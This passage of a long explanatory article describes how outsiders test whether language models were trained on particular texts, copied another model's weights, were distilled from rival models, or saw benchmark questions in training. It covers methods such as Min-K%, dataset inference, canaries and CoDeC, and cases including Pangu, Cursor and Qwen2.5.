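| cold | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| marmalade | 0.001 | 0.02 |

The simplest score is the average loss, the same penalty that developers use in training:

average loss = −(1 ÷ number of tokens) × sum of ln(probability of each token)

This comes to 4.01 for the first column and 2.81 for the second. A lower loss suggests that the sentence was in the training data.

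Ordinary words such as "The" contribute little to the difference, because any model can predict them about equally well. In 2023, Weijia Shi and colleagues proposed a score called Min-K%, which uses only the words that the model found most surprising. Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, explain the reasoning: an unfamiliar text should contain a few tokens with very low probabilities, and a familiar one should contain fewer of them. The formula is:

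Min-K% score = (1 ÷ number of tokens in E) × sum of ln(probability of each token in E)

E is the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. If K is 40, E contains two of the five words, "parrot" and "marmalade". The score is −5.76 for the first column and −3.57 for the second, a gap of 2.19, compared with 1.20 for average loss. The tester chooses a threshold and treats any text that scores above it as training data.

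Both scores have trouble with texts that are easy to predict anyway. A weather forecast full of stock phrases will have a low loss in almost any model, whether or not the developer used it. One remedy is to calibrate the score against a reference model, a second model whose developer did not use the text:

calibrated score = loss in the reference model − loss in the tested model

If the forecast has a loss of 1.5 in both models, its calibrated score is zero. If the novelist's sentence has a loss of 4.0 in the reference model and 2.8 in the tested one, its score is 1.2, which suggests the tested model may have been trained on it. But a good reference model is hard to find. Another developer may have collected the same novel, which would hide the difference. The tested model may also be better at fiction, which would create a difference even if it wasn't trained on the novel. Another method,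 Zlib, needs no second model. It divides the loss by the size of the text after ordinary file compression, which roughly adjusts for how repetitive the text is.

All of these scores require token probabilities, which anyone can calculate from open weights. Customers of a closed service often see only the answers, and Janicki and colleagues found that tests based on answers alone barely work. They tried several on six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. One test hides a name in a passage and asks the model to fill it in, and another asks the model to pick the original passage from a set that also includes three paraphrases. Researchers usually grade such tests by AUC, the chance that a random training text scores higher than a random unseen text. All the tests had an AUC of about 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

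The researchers didn't know for certain what was in the training data, so they assumed that it included passages from 2020 and excluded passages written after the models' cut-off dates. They also found that more advanced models tended to give more right answers on both kinds of passage, presumably because a capable model can often work out a missing name from the context.

### The best test so far

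Researchers can grade membership tests properly only on a model with published training data. *OLMO-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, October 2026) uses OLMo 2, a fully open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. The benchmark covers nine types of text, including web pages, academic papers, code and maths problems, from three stages of training.

For each type of text, they collected unseen comparison texts from the same source as the training texts. They searched the whole training corpus for every run of 13 consecutive tokens in each candidate, and kept the candidate only if fewer than 20% of its runs appeared there. The overlap in the texts they kept averaged 5.31%.

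The researchers also chose training texts that resembled the unseen ones in word frequencies and, where possible, in date and quality. Both groups of academic papers, for example, had average dates in mid-December 2022. OLMo's developers had applied a quality cut-off to some sources, so the researchers took training texts from just above the cut-off and unseen texts from just below it. Finally, they trained a simple classifier to tell the groups apart from word counts alone, without access to OLMo. It scored between 0.48 and 0.52 on every type of text, so word counts revealed almost no difference between the groups.

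They then ran 18 membership tests on four sizes of OLMo 2, from 1 to 32 billion parameters. Only three of the tests learn from labelled examples.

| Test | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Zlib | 0.68 |
| Best test that learns from labelled examples | 0.68 |
| Min-K% | 0.66 |
| Average loss | 0.65 |
| Average of the tests that need no labelled examples | 0.58 |

These are poor results. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, then at an AUC of 0.68, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of unseen texts would catch only about 16% of training texts. If the novelist tested 1,000 passages with this threshold, and 100 of them were in the training data, she would correctly flag about 16 and wrongly flag about 45.

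The type of text mattered much more than the stage of training. Among the more effective tests, the average AUC was 0.50 for academic papers and 0.62 for web pages, but 0.88 for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 0.90 for a version with worked solutions. GSM8K is a widely used benchmark, so membership inference may be more useful for finding benchmark questions than novels. Bigger models were easier to test, with the average AUC across tests that need no labelled examples rising from 0.56 at one billion parameters to 0.60 at 13 billion, but only to 0.61 at 32 billion.

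Shi and colleagues also checked their five best tests on OLMo 3 and on models from two other families with suitable open data, and found similar patterns. All of these models have published data, and a model with secret data could be easier or harder to test.

### Why earlier results looked better

Researchers had reported far better results on older benchmarks. Janicki and colleagues say that one method, EM-MIA, got almost perfect results in earlier work. It scored 0.57 on OLMo-Detect.

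A test could often do well on the older benchmarks without learning anything about the model. WikiMIA, for instance, used Wikipedia text from before 2017 as training data and text from after 2023 as unseen data, so a test could separate the two by picking out passages that mention recent events. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das and colleagues built simple classifiers that looked only at the texts, and these did better than published membership tests on several benchmarks.

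Shi and colleagues measured the effect by building a second version of their benchmark, in which they drew training texts at random instead of matching them to the unseen ones. On mathematical web pages, the AUC rose by 0.42 for EM-MIA and by 0.29 for average loss, but fell by 0.31 for Zlib. A mismatch in date or style can therefore make a test look better or worse, so an investigator can't correct an old result by subtracting a standard amount.

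People with real complaints can make the same mistake. A newspaper might compare its 2022 articles, which it thinks a developer used for training, with articles it published after the model's release. The older articles would probably be more predictable to the model even if the developer had never used the newspaper, because the model would have learned about the people and events of 2022 from other sources.

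### Pooling weak signals

A newspaper has an advantage over the novelist with a single sentence because it owns thousands of articles. In 2024, Maini and colleagues proposed dataset inference, which combines many weak signals to judge whether a model was trained on a whole collection. The owner needs the texts they suspect were used and a comparison set of similar texts that the developer could not have used, such as unpublished drafts. The owner applies several membership tests to every text, uses part of each set to learn which tests are informative, and checks whether the remaining texts in the two sets have different average scores.

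This works because averaging over more texts reduces random noise. Suppose training on a text raises its score by only a fifth of the normal spread between texts. With 10 texts in each set, the difference would be about 0.45 standard errors, which could easily occur by chance. With 1,000 in each set, it would be about 4.5, which would be very unlikely to occur by chance. Maini and colleagues tested the method on the Pile, a large public dataset, and reliably distinguished parts that a model had trained on from parts that its developers had held out. They reported no false positives.

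Pooling also makes a small bias look like strong evidence. Editors remove clumsy phrases from drafts before publication, so published articles may be slightly more predictable than drafts to any model. If this raises their scores by a twentieth of a standard deviation, nobody would notice it with 10 articles. With 10,000 articles and 10,000 drafts, the difference would be about 3.5 standard errors, and the newspaper might accuse a developer that had never trained on its work. Dataset inference is much more convincing if the owner held back a random selection of finished texts before publishing the rest, but few owners have had a reason to do that.

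### Why a high score isn't proof

Zhang and colleagues make a more general objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove That a Model Was Trained on Your Data* (2024). They argue that before accusing a developer of using a text, an investigator should know the test's false positive rate, which is the chance that it would flag the text if the developer had not used it. The direct way to measure this is to retrain the model many times on the same data minus the disputed text and see how often the test still flags it. Outsiders can't do this because they don't have the rest of the data and large training runs are very expensive.

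Investigators therefore use substitutes. They may estimate the false positive rate on other texts that the developer didn't use, but the disputed text might be more predictable than those. They may try the test on other models, but those were trained on different data and have different abilities. A test that wrongly flags only 1% of other texts could be much more likely to wrongly flag the disputed one.

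The argument is convincing about proof, but a weak test can still be useful. A high score might justify asking a developer for its records, though it can't substitute for them. The EU AI Office can demand documents, and a court can order a company to disclose its data.

Zhang and colleagues suggest several kinds of evidence that do better. One is a random canary, a piece of text that an author plants in a work before publishing it so that they can look for it later. A website owner could pick one of 1,000 equally plausible made-up sentences at random, put it on a page and keep the other 999 secret. When a new model comes out, the owner measures how predictable each of the 1,000 sentences is to the model. If the developer didn't train on the page, the published sentence is as likely to come first as any of the others, so the chance of its doing so is exactly 1 in 1,000. More generally:

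false positive rate = k ÷ N

for a rule that accuses the developer if the canary ranks in the top k of N sentences. Nobody has to retrain the model, because the owner's random choice takes the place of the missing comparison.

Canaries don't help with text an author has already published without one. The developer may also filter out odd sentences, or the model may train on the page without memorising the canary, so a low rank doesn't rule out that the developer used the page. A high rank shows that the sentence reached the training data, though possibly through someone else's copy of the page.

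The other good evidence is verbatim extraction, in which an investigator gives a model the start of a passage and the model continues it word for word. A model might complete a common phrase by chance, but it is very unlikely to reproduce a long passage from an obscure novel that way. With open weights, the investigator can calculate the exact probability of a continuation instead of estimating it from thousands of samples. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper et al., 2025) used this method and found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to have at least an even chance of reproducing 50-token passages. To reach even odds over 50 tokens, a model has to give each correct token a probability of about 0.986 on average, which is far higher than normal for ordinary prose.

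Most of the tested books showed much less memorisation, and a failure to extract a book doesn't mean that the developer left it out of the training data. Even a successful extraction leaves some doubt about the source. Fans quote Harry Potter all over the web, so a model could learn famous passages even if its developer never obtained the book. That explanation becomes less plausible as the recovered passages get longer and more obscure.

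### Testing whether one model descends from another

A developer can also start from someone else's weights instead of random ones. If it fine-tunes them and publishes the result, anyone can compare the two sets of weights. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so the fine-tuned weights are almost identical to the base model's. Two models trained separately from random starting points normally lack this resemblance, even if their developers used the same data.

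Someone who copies a model can make the copying harder to detect by reordering the network's internal units. The order of many units is arbitrary, so rearranging them along with the weights that connect them doesn't change the model's answers. An investigator then has to match up the units that do the same job before comparing the two models' weights, because a number-by-number comparison would otherwise miss the relationship.

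The arbitrary order of a model's units also provides a statistical test. If two developers trained their models separately, unit 500 in one model has no special connection with unit 500 in the other. An investigator can shuffle the units of one model 999 times and measure how closely each shuffled version resembles the other model. If the original order produces a closer match than every shuffle, the chance of that happening with independent models is 1 in 1,000. As with random canaries, the investigator knows the false positive rate without training another model. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Zhu and colleagues developed tests of this kind and identified every related pair among 21 open-weights models (210 pairs).

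### The dispute over Pangu

A dispute in July 2025 showed what can happen without a known false positive rate. Huawei had just released the weights of Pangu Pro, a model with 72 billion parameters. An anonymous group called HonestAGI posted an analysis on GitHub alleging that Huawei had derived the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The whole models could not be compared number by number because their structures differ. Pangu Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, while Qwen2.5-14B uses all of them.

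HonestAGI instead measured how spread out the weights were in certain parts of each layer. It then compared how this spread changed from the first layer to the last in the two models, and reported a correlation of 0.927. That correlation is high, but it is based on a few short curves that summarise billions of weights, and two models might have similar curves because their developers used similar designs and training methods.

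Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied that it had built Pangu Pro by further training another company's model. It acknowledged using some open-source code and said it had followed the licences. A GitHub reply attributed to a Pangu developer claimed that the same method gave correlations above 0.8 for other pairs, including a Baichuan model and a Qwen model. If those models are unrelated, the 0.927 correlation is much weaker evidence for the accusation. Someone claiming to work on Pangu then published an anonymous account supporting the accusation, but outsiders could not confirm who wrote it.

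HonestAGI's analysis justified further investigation, but it didn't establish that Huawei had copied Qwen. That would have required showing how often the method gives a score of 0.927 for large models known to be independent.

### How people found out about Cursor

Outsiders can't compare two models' weights if one company keeps its weights private, as Anysphere does with Cursor's model, Composer 2. They can only look at the outputs, which can mislead. For example, a model that calls itself ChatGPT may have learned to do so from ChatGPT conversations that people posted online, without being built on OpenAI's weights or trained on answers deliberately collected from ChatGPT.

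One of the better tests based on outputs uses the order of the training data. Models tend to memorise text from late in training better than text from early on, so a developer that shuffled its training data at random can check whether a suspect model assigns higher probability to the later texts. An unrelated model's probabilities shouldn't correlate with that random order. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this in 2025 on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models and found very strong evidence of descent in all but six. The test requires the original developer's training order. It also requires a way to estimate the probability that the suspect model assigns to a given text, which a commercial product may not provide.

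People learned where Composer 2 came from without such a test. Soon after its release in March 2026, a developer who posts as Fynn inspected Cursor's communication with its servers and saw a model name that included "kimi-k2p5". Cursor then confirmed that it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and said that most of the computing behind the final model had gone into its own further training. Moonshot said that Cursor was using the model under an authorised commercial arrangement. If Cursor had renamed the model internally, users might still not know where it came from.

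### The advisory on distillation

Distillation, or training on another model's answers, is harder to detect than copied weights. The developer can start from its own randomly initialised network, so the two models' weights need not resemble each other. The biggest current dispute about where models come from is also about distillation.

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that the companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies say that Moonshot used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and GPT-4o data to train Kimi K2.

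The agencies describe in detail how the companies got access, through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where requests come from, and through premium subscriptions that teams of developers shared. But in the summary and the accounts of DeepSeek and Moonshot, they cite no test of any model's weights. They list the models each company allegedly used and what it wanted from them, but readers have to take the attribution on trust.

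Anthropic, an interested party because it sells Claude, gave more detail about its methods when it made a similar accusation in February. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three companies: over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, information attached to the requests, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reports that OpenAI also accused Moonshot on 30 September.

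If the attributions are right, this is good evidence that the companies collected a great many answers, but weaker evidence of what they did with them. The agencies themselves say that MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to develop its own software, which would produce heavy traffic without any distillation. But Anthropic has some evidence of a connection with training. It says that it detected MiniMax's campaign before the company released the model it was training, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's launch.

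The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is the core of these companies' development and "not merely a supplement". The volumes alone don't establish this. Developers pretrain large models on trillions of tokens, so a few billion tokens would be well under 1% of the total. A small amount of excellent data can make a big difference in fine-tuning, but measuring that difference requires comparing the model with a version trained without the data. Outsiders can't make that comparison, for the same reason they can't measure the false positive rate of a membership test.

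Some of the dates are also puzzling. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but the list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. It updated both later, so the agencies may mean later versions, but anyone checking the claim would need to know which weights to download.

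### The replies

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not publicly answered Anthropic's February accusation when TechInformed reported it.

The Chinese government replied instead. The Foreign Ministry called the September claims "unfounded accusations or smears". The Commerce Ministry called them groundless and described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. It had made much the same argument about Kimi K3 in the summer, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, and added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Fortune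 (2026) reports one such case, in which the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. That case doesn't address the charge that the Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts and broke the terms of service.

When American officials first accused Moonshot over K3 in July, an employee, Randy Xian, gave a more specific reply. In a sarcastic post quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), he pointed out that Fable 5 became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. Nobody could have pretrained a new frontier model in that time, but fine-tuning is much faster, and a company with a nearly finished model could have fine-tuned it on Fable 5's answers. The dates therefore limit how much Moonshot could have gained from Fable 5, but they don't rule out that Moonshot used it.

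### Could anyone check from the weights?

The American companies could run a better test than any they have described. OpenAI presumably has records of some of the GPT-4o answers it sent to suspicious accounts, and Kimi K2's weights are public. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so OpenAI could make each sent answer a random canary by having GPT-4o answer the same prompt another 999 times and keeping those answers private. If Moonshot didn't train on the sent answer, K2 should be no more likely to generate it than the unsent ones. If the sent answers ranked unusually high in probability across thousands of prompts, that would be strong evidence that they had reached K2's training data.

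It might not work, because each answer would probably leave only a faint trace and Moonshot could have reworded the answers before training on them. An outside examiner would also have to see OpenAI's records to make sure that OpenAI hadn't picked out the sent answers after looking at the results. But a positive result would be much harder to dismiss than an internet address.

Companies can also prepare for such a test by watermarking their answers, which means nudging the choice of words according to a secret rule. Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model trained on watermarked text can retain a detectable trace of the rule, even if only a small part of its training text was watermarked. The NSA, CISA and FBI already advise American companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, though the stated aim is to make the answers less useful for training. A company that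 altered them according to a secret random rule could later check the weights of any model the suspects released for traces of that rule.

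## Can anyone tell whether a model was trained on the benchmark questions?

Benchmark questions should be easier to detect in training data than novels, because their exact wording is public and copies circulate widely. Membership inference did little better than guessing on academic papers, but much better on the school maths problems in GSM8K. Whether a model was trained on the questions matters to anyone who chooses a model by its scores, because a leaked question can raise a score without making the model any better.

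Suppose a model can really solve 60% of a benchmark's questions, and 20% of the questions leaked into its training data with their answers. If it recalls every leaked answer, and the leaked questions are no easier than the rest:

score = share not leaked × real ability + share leaked × recall rate

This gives 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 1.00, or 68%. The extra eight points could put the model ahead of a better one, even though it hasn't improved at solving new problems.

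Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, measured how large this effect can be. They fine-tuned one version of a Mistral model on general instructions, and a second on the same instructions plus some benchmark questions, included three times each. They did this with TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects.

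| Questions in the test | TruthfulQA, clean model | TruthfulQA, contaminated model | MMLU, clean model | MMLU, contaminated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leaked questions | 28.7% | 97.6% | 45.1% | 89.2% |
| Reworded versions of them | 24.9% | 97.1% | 43.4% | 87.5% |
| Other questions from the same benchmark | 26.9% | 86.1% | 40.6% | 47.5% |

On MMLU, the contaminated model gained 44 points on the leaked questions but only 7 on the others, so most of the gain on the leaked questions came from memorisation. On TruthfulQA, it gained 59 points even on questions it hadn't trained on. It may have learned what the benchmark's correct answers tend to look like, which would help with any question in the same style.

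### Searching the training data

Anyone who has the training data can search it for the benchmark questions, usually by looking for long runs of words that appear in both. This finds exact copies but misses reworded ones. For example, "A baker sold 48 rolls on Monday and half as many on Tuesday" has no long run of words in common with "On Tuesday the shop sold 24 buns, half of Monday's total", and a Spanish translation might share only the numbers. Yet in Chai and colleagues' experiment, rewording the leaked questions barely reduced how much they helped the model.

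The search can also raise false alarms. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of SQuAD, a reading test built from Wikipedia passages. SQuAD overlaps with the training data of any model trained on Wikipedia, even if that data didn't include the test questions.

With most open-weights models, only the developer can search the training data for benchmark questions. Outsiders have to trust the developer's report, if there is one, and Oren and colleagues point out that developers' filters have sometimes failed because of bugs. To check for themselves, outsiders need a test that works on the model itself.

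### The order of the questions

Oren and colleagues' test uses the order in which a benchmark's questions appear in its published file. In many benchmarks this order is arbitrary, so there is no reason for a model that has never seen the file to assign it a higher probability than any other order. A model trained on the file may have learned the order of the questions, and would then assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one.

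The tester uses token probabilities to compute the probability of the whole file in its published order, then does the same for a number of random shuffles:

p = (number of shuffles more probable than the published order + 1) ÷ (number of shuffles + 1)

Suppose a tester tries 19 shuffles and the published order scores higher than all of them. If the model wasn't trained on the benchmark, the published order is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20 orders, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of coming first. That gives a p-value of (0 + 1) ÷ (19 + 1), or 0.05. If two shuffles had scored higher, p would be 3 ÷ 20, or 0.15, which is weak evidence. As with random canaries, the tester knows the false positive rate without retraining the model.

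With 19 shuffles, p can't fall below 0.05, however large the published order's lead. A lower p-value requires more shuffles, and each one requires running the whole file through the model again. To avoid this, Oren and colleagues also divide the file into about 50 pieces, compare the published order in each piece with the average of its shuffles, and test whether the published order tends to do better across the pieces. This gave a p-value of about 2 in 100 billion for one leaked dataset, which would have taken about 50 billion shuffles of the whole file to match.

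To check the test, researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets. The test detected all seven sets that appeared ten or more times in the training data, and missed all three that appeared once. In a further experiment, it became reliable when a set appeared about four times.

They then tried the test on public models, including Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and found little evidence of contamination. The most suspicious result was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral on a set of science questions. They were cautious about it because they had run dozens of tests, which made a low p-value more likely to occur by chance.

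The calculation also assumes that the published order is arbitrary. Oren and colleagues dropped 14 of MMLU's 57 files because the test flagged them on models that couldn't have trained on them. A file that groups similar questions together would have this effect, since each question makes the next more predictable to any model. The same problem could also affect the results in *MEGAVERSE* (2023), which applied the test to multilingual benchmarks and flagged every model it tried except the base version of Google's Gemma. XQuAD, one of the flagged benchmarks, has several questions about each paragraph. Gemma's clean result is some reassurance, but settling the matter would require testing more models known to be clean.

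Even a perfect version of the test would detect only training on copies of the benchmark file. If a developer collected the same questions one at a time from homework forums, the model would not see them in their published order, and the test would miss them.

### Qwen2.5 and the unfinished questions

A tester can also show the model the beginning of a benchmark question and see whether it writes the rest, which requires only the model's output. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this method on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, the best-known contamination study of an open-weights family.

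One question in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given only those words, Qwen2.5-7B correctly continued that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then worked out the right answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question about divisors. Wu and colleagues repeated this for six benchmarks, showing the models the first 60% of each question and counting how often they reproduced the remaining 40% exactly:

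| Benchmark | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This is very strong evidence that MATH-500 questions were in Qwen2.5's training data. If the model were guessing how questions end because it is good at maths, it should also have completed some from the newer benchmarks, but its rate there was zero. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found a similar contrast between MATH-500 and AIME 2025. Qwen had no systematic advantage over Llama at completing general-knowledge questions, so it isn't just unusually good at finishing sentences.

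The leak may have been accidental. Wu and colleagues note that GitHub repositories hold benchmark problems with their official solutions, and a developer collecting text from the whole web would have trouble removing every copy. The completion rates don't measure how many points the leak added to Qwen's score, because a model may be able to solve a memorised question without relying on memory.

Wu and colleagues tried to explain why Qwen models' maths scores rose when other researchers trained them by reinforcement learning with random rewards, while Llama's hardly did. Reinforcement learning normally rewards a model for each good answer. Either the random rewards brought out Qwen's real ability in maths, or they made it more likely to produce answers it had memorised.

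To separate these explanations, Wu and colleagues needed questions that Qwen could not have seen, so they wrote a program that generates random arithmetic problems with 1 to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of a given length and tested it on 300 others. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards produced no reliable improvement, and rewards for wrong answers made the model collapse. They concluded that contamination explained the earlier gains.

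This conclusion is less secure than the contamination finding. Long arithmetic is quite different from competition maths, and Qwen2.5 made more errors as the number of steps grew. Random rewards might bring out an ability only where the model is already strong. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) accepts that contamination is a valid concern but argues that a model can be strong at a task without having seen the test. In one of its examples, Qwen2.5-7B did well on a set of reasoning problems but couldn't complete any of the questions when they were truncated.

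Prompt formatting also accounted for some of the reported improvement. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models scored much worse when the questions were laid out in the official chat format. Much of the apparent gain from training came from the model adapting to that format and returning to the score it could already reach without it.

Later work has mostly supported the finding of contamination. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports the same pattern in the newer Qwen3-8B and no memorisation effect in Llama or OLMo. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (October 2026) still treats Wu and colleagues' result as a reason to examine gains on familiar benchmarks more closely.

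### Adding examples from the same benchmark

Few models will recite half a benchmark, so testers also look for subtler signs. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues developed one of the most promising recent methods, CoDeC, at NVIDIA, a chip company that also releases its own models (*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, 2025).

The tester measures how predictable a benchmark question is to the model, then puts another question from the same benchmark in front of it and measures again. If the benchmark is new to the model, the extra example usually helps by showing the style and format. If the model has memorised the benchmark, the example teaches it little and may disrupt its recall. The score is the share of questions that become less predictable:

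CoDeC score = questions made less predictable by the added example ÷ all questions tested

If the example makes 170 out of 200 questions less predictable, the score is 85%. Zawalski and colleagues treat any score above 80% as a warning sign. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, but some reach 60%, so the researchers recommend comparing several models on the same benchmark and looking for outliers. Like the order test, the method requires token probabilities.

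On models with known training data, the method separated datasets a model had trained on from datasets it hadn't with an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.76 for average loss. Zawalski and colleagues then tested more than 40 recent models on common benchmarks. Most scored well below the level that would suggest training on the benchmark, though a few came close to it or stood out from the rest on particular benchmarks.

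CoDeC can detect training on reworded questions, because a model trained on them also learns the benchmark's style. For the same reason, it can't show that the questions themselves leaked. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on part of MMLU, its CoDeC score also became high for the MMLU questions they had held back.

That is a serious drawback, because many benchmarks have separate training and test questions. Developers can openly and legitimately train on GSM8K's training questions, but training on its test questions defeats the purpose of the test. An auditor needs to know which set a developer used.

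### How the tests do on realistic audits

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, June 2026) tested CoDeC and two versions of dataset inference in 335 checks on 25 models. Dataset inference looks at many texts and combines the evidence about whether each one was in the training data. In the newer version, post-hoc dataset inference, another model writes the unseen texts used for comparison. Only 201 of the 335 results (60%) were correct.

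One experiment used small samples of the Pile, the public dataset used to train the Pythia models. Half of the samples came from text that the models had trained on and half from text that they had not. Ordinary dataset inference was right in 28 of 32 cases. CoDeC flagged all 32 as training data, so it was right in 16. Post-hoc dataset inference was right in only 12, because 2,000 documents were too few to train a model that could write convincing comparison texts.

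Dataset inference did worse on real benchmarks. OLMo 2's developers had used GSM8K's training questions but not those of MMLU or DROP, a reading test. In all three sizes of OLMo 2, the method correctly flagged GSM8K but wrongly flagged MMLU and DROP. It used each benchmark's test questions as the unseen comparison, and these probably differed from the training questions in difficulty or style. The method also missed the training questions of a medical exam in all seven medical models.

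Zarzecki and colleagues ran the methods with default settings, and careful tuning might have improved the results. But an outside auditor of a model with undisclosed training data has no known answers to tune against. On such models, the tests flagged most families on at least some benchmarks. On GSM8K's training questions, dataset inference flagged Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2, and Google's Gemma 3 was the only family it did not flag. Given the false alarms on OLMo 2, these flags are only a reason to ask Alibaba and Meta about their data. Even a correct flag would not be evidence of cheating, because it concerns the benchmark's training questions rather than its test questions.

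### What a negative result means

A test can come back negative because the model wasn't trained on the benchmark questions or because the test was too weak to detect that it was. Statisticians call a test's chance of detecting a real effect its power. The order test, for example, has almost no power to detect a benchmark that appears in the training data only once.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, worked out in August what determines the power of a contamination audit. It depends on the number of questions, the share that leaked, and how far training on a question shifts its score. For a test with a 5% false positive rate and 80% power, the approximate number of questions required is:

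questions needed = (2.486 ÷ (share leaked × shift in score))²

The shift is the difference between the average scores of leaked and clean questions, divided by the normal spread among clean ones. If 10% of a benchmark leaked and the shift is 0.5, the audit needs about 2,470 questions to be reliable. MATH-500 has only 500, so at the same shift, at least 22% of them would need to have leaked. For an AIME exam, which has 30 questions, at least 91% would need to have leaked.

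A better score can make the shift larger, but only up to a limit. Shihab and colleagues prove that when the product of the leaked share, the strength of the best possible signal and the square root of the number of questions is small enough, no test based on the same observations can flag contaminated models much more often than it flags clean ones. Detecting a leaked share half as large therefore takes four times as many questions, and an auditor can't add questions to somebody else's benchmark.

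Even the formula was too optimistic. The researchers trained small models on random halves of various text collections, so they knew exactly which texts each model was trained on, and checked that a classifier given only the text couldn't tell the halves apart. Nine combinations of model and text passed this check. In all nine, using the number of questions from the formula gave less than the intended 80% power, with results from 1% to 74%. A planner that simulated the actual test did better, reaching between 78.5% and 92% power in eight cases, but it returned no number in the ninth.

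In another experiment, a small model (160 million parameters) was trained on 200 SQuAD questions, four times each. Training on exact copies shifted the score by 1.01, on reworded copies by 0.70, and on copies with the word order scrambled by 0.44. Training on the answers alone produced no detectable shift. With shifts of this size, an audit would need about twice as many questions to detect rewording as to detect exact copying. The numbers could be quite different for a large model.

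A negative test result, like an absence of fault reports from users, is more reassuring when a problem was more likely to be detected. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is contaminated. If a test with 20% power and a 5% false positive rate finds nothing, that chance falls only to about 27%. With 95% power, it would fall to about 2%. Readers can't tell how reassuring a finding of "no evidence of contamination" is unless the report also gives the test's power.

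An auditor needs examples of leaked and clean questions to estimate the shift, and outsiders usually don't have these for a model whose training data is secret. They can make a leaked set by fine-tuning the model on new questions, but questions the model saw at the end of training may leave a stronger trace than ones it saw once, months earlier.

### Reasoning models and closed services

Contamination is especially hard to detect in reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model on worked solutions to half of the questions in six benchmarks, then tested whether ten detection methods could tell that half from the other. This training raised the model's average score from 38.4% to 47.2%. Several methods could detect the contamination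 to some extent, and the best had an average AUC of 0.89.

The researchers then briefly trained the model with reinforcement learning on clean questions, and all ten methods did worse. The AUC for average loss fell from 0.75 to 0.61, and it kept falling with more training. But the leak still raised the model's score, which was 45.6%, compared with 40.5% for a model that had the same training without the leak. A developer could therefore erase most of the evidence unintentionally, because this kind of training is a normal stage in building a reasoning model.

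Wang and colleagues also contaminated models that could already reason well. The score of one model based on Llama rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, yet most detection methods did little better than guessing. The models had also become more confident on questions they hadn't seen, so there was little difference in confidence to detect. The detection methods also had no access to the worked solutions the models had trained on, which a real developer would be unlikely to publish.

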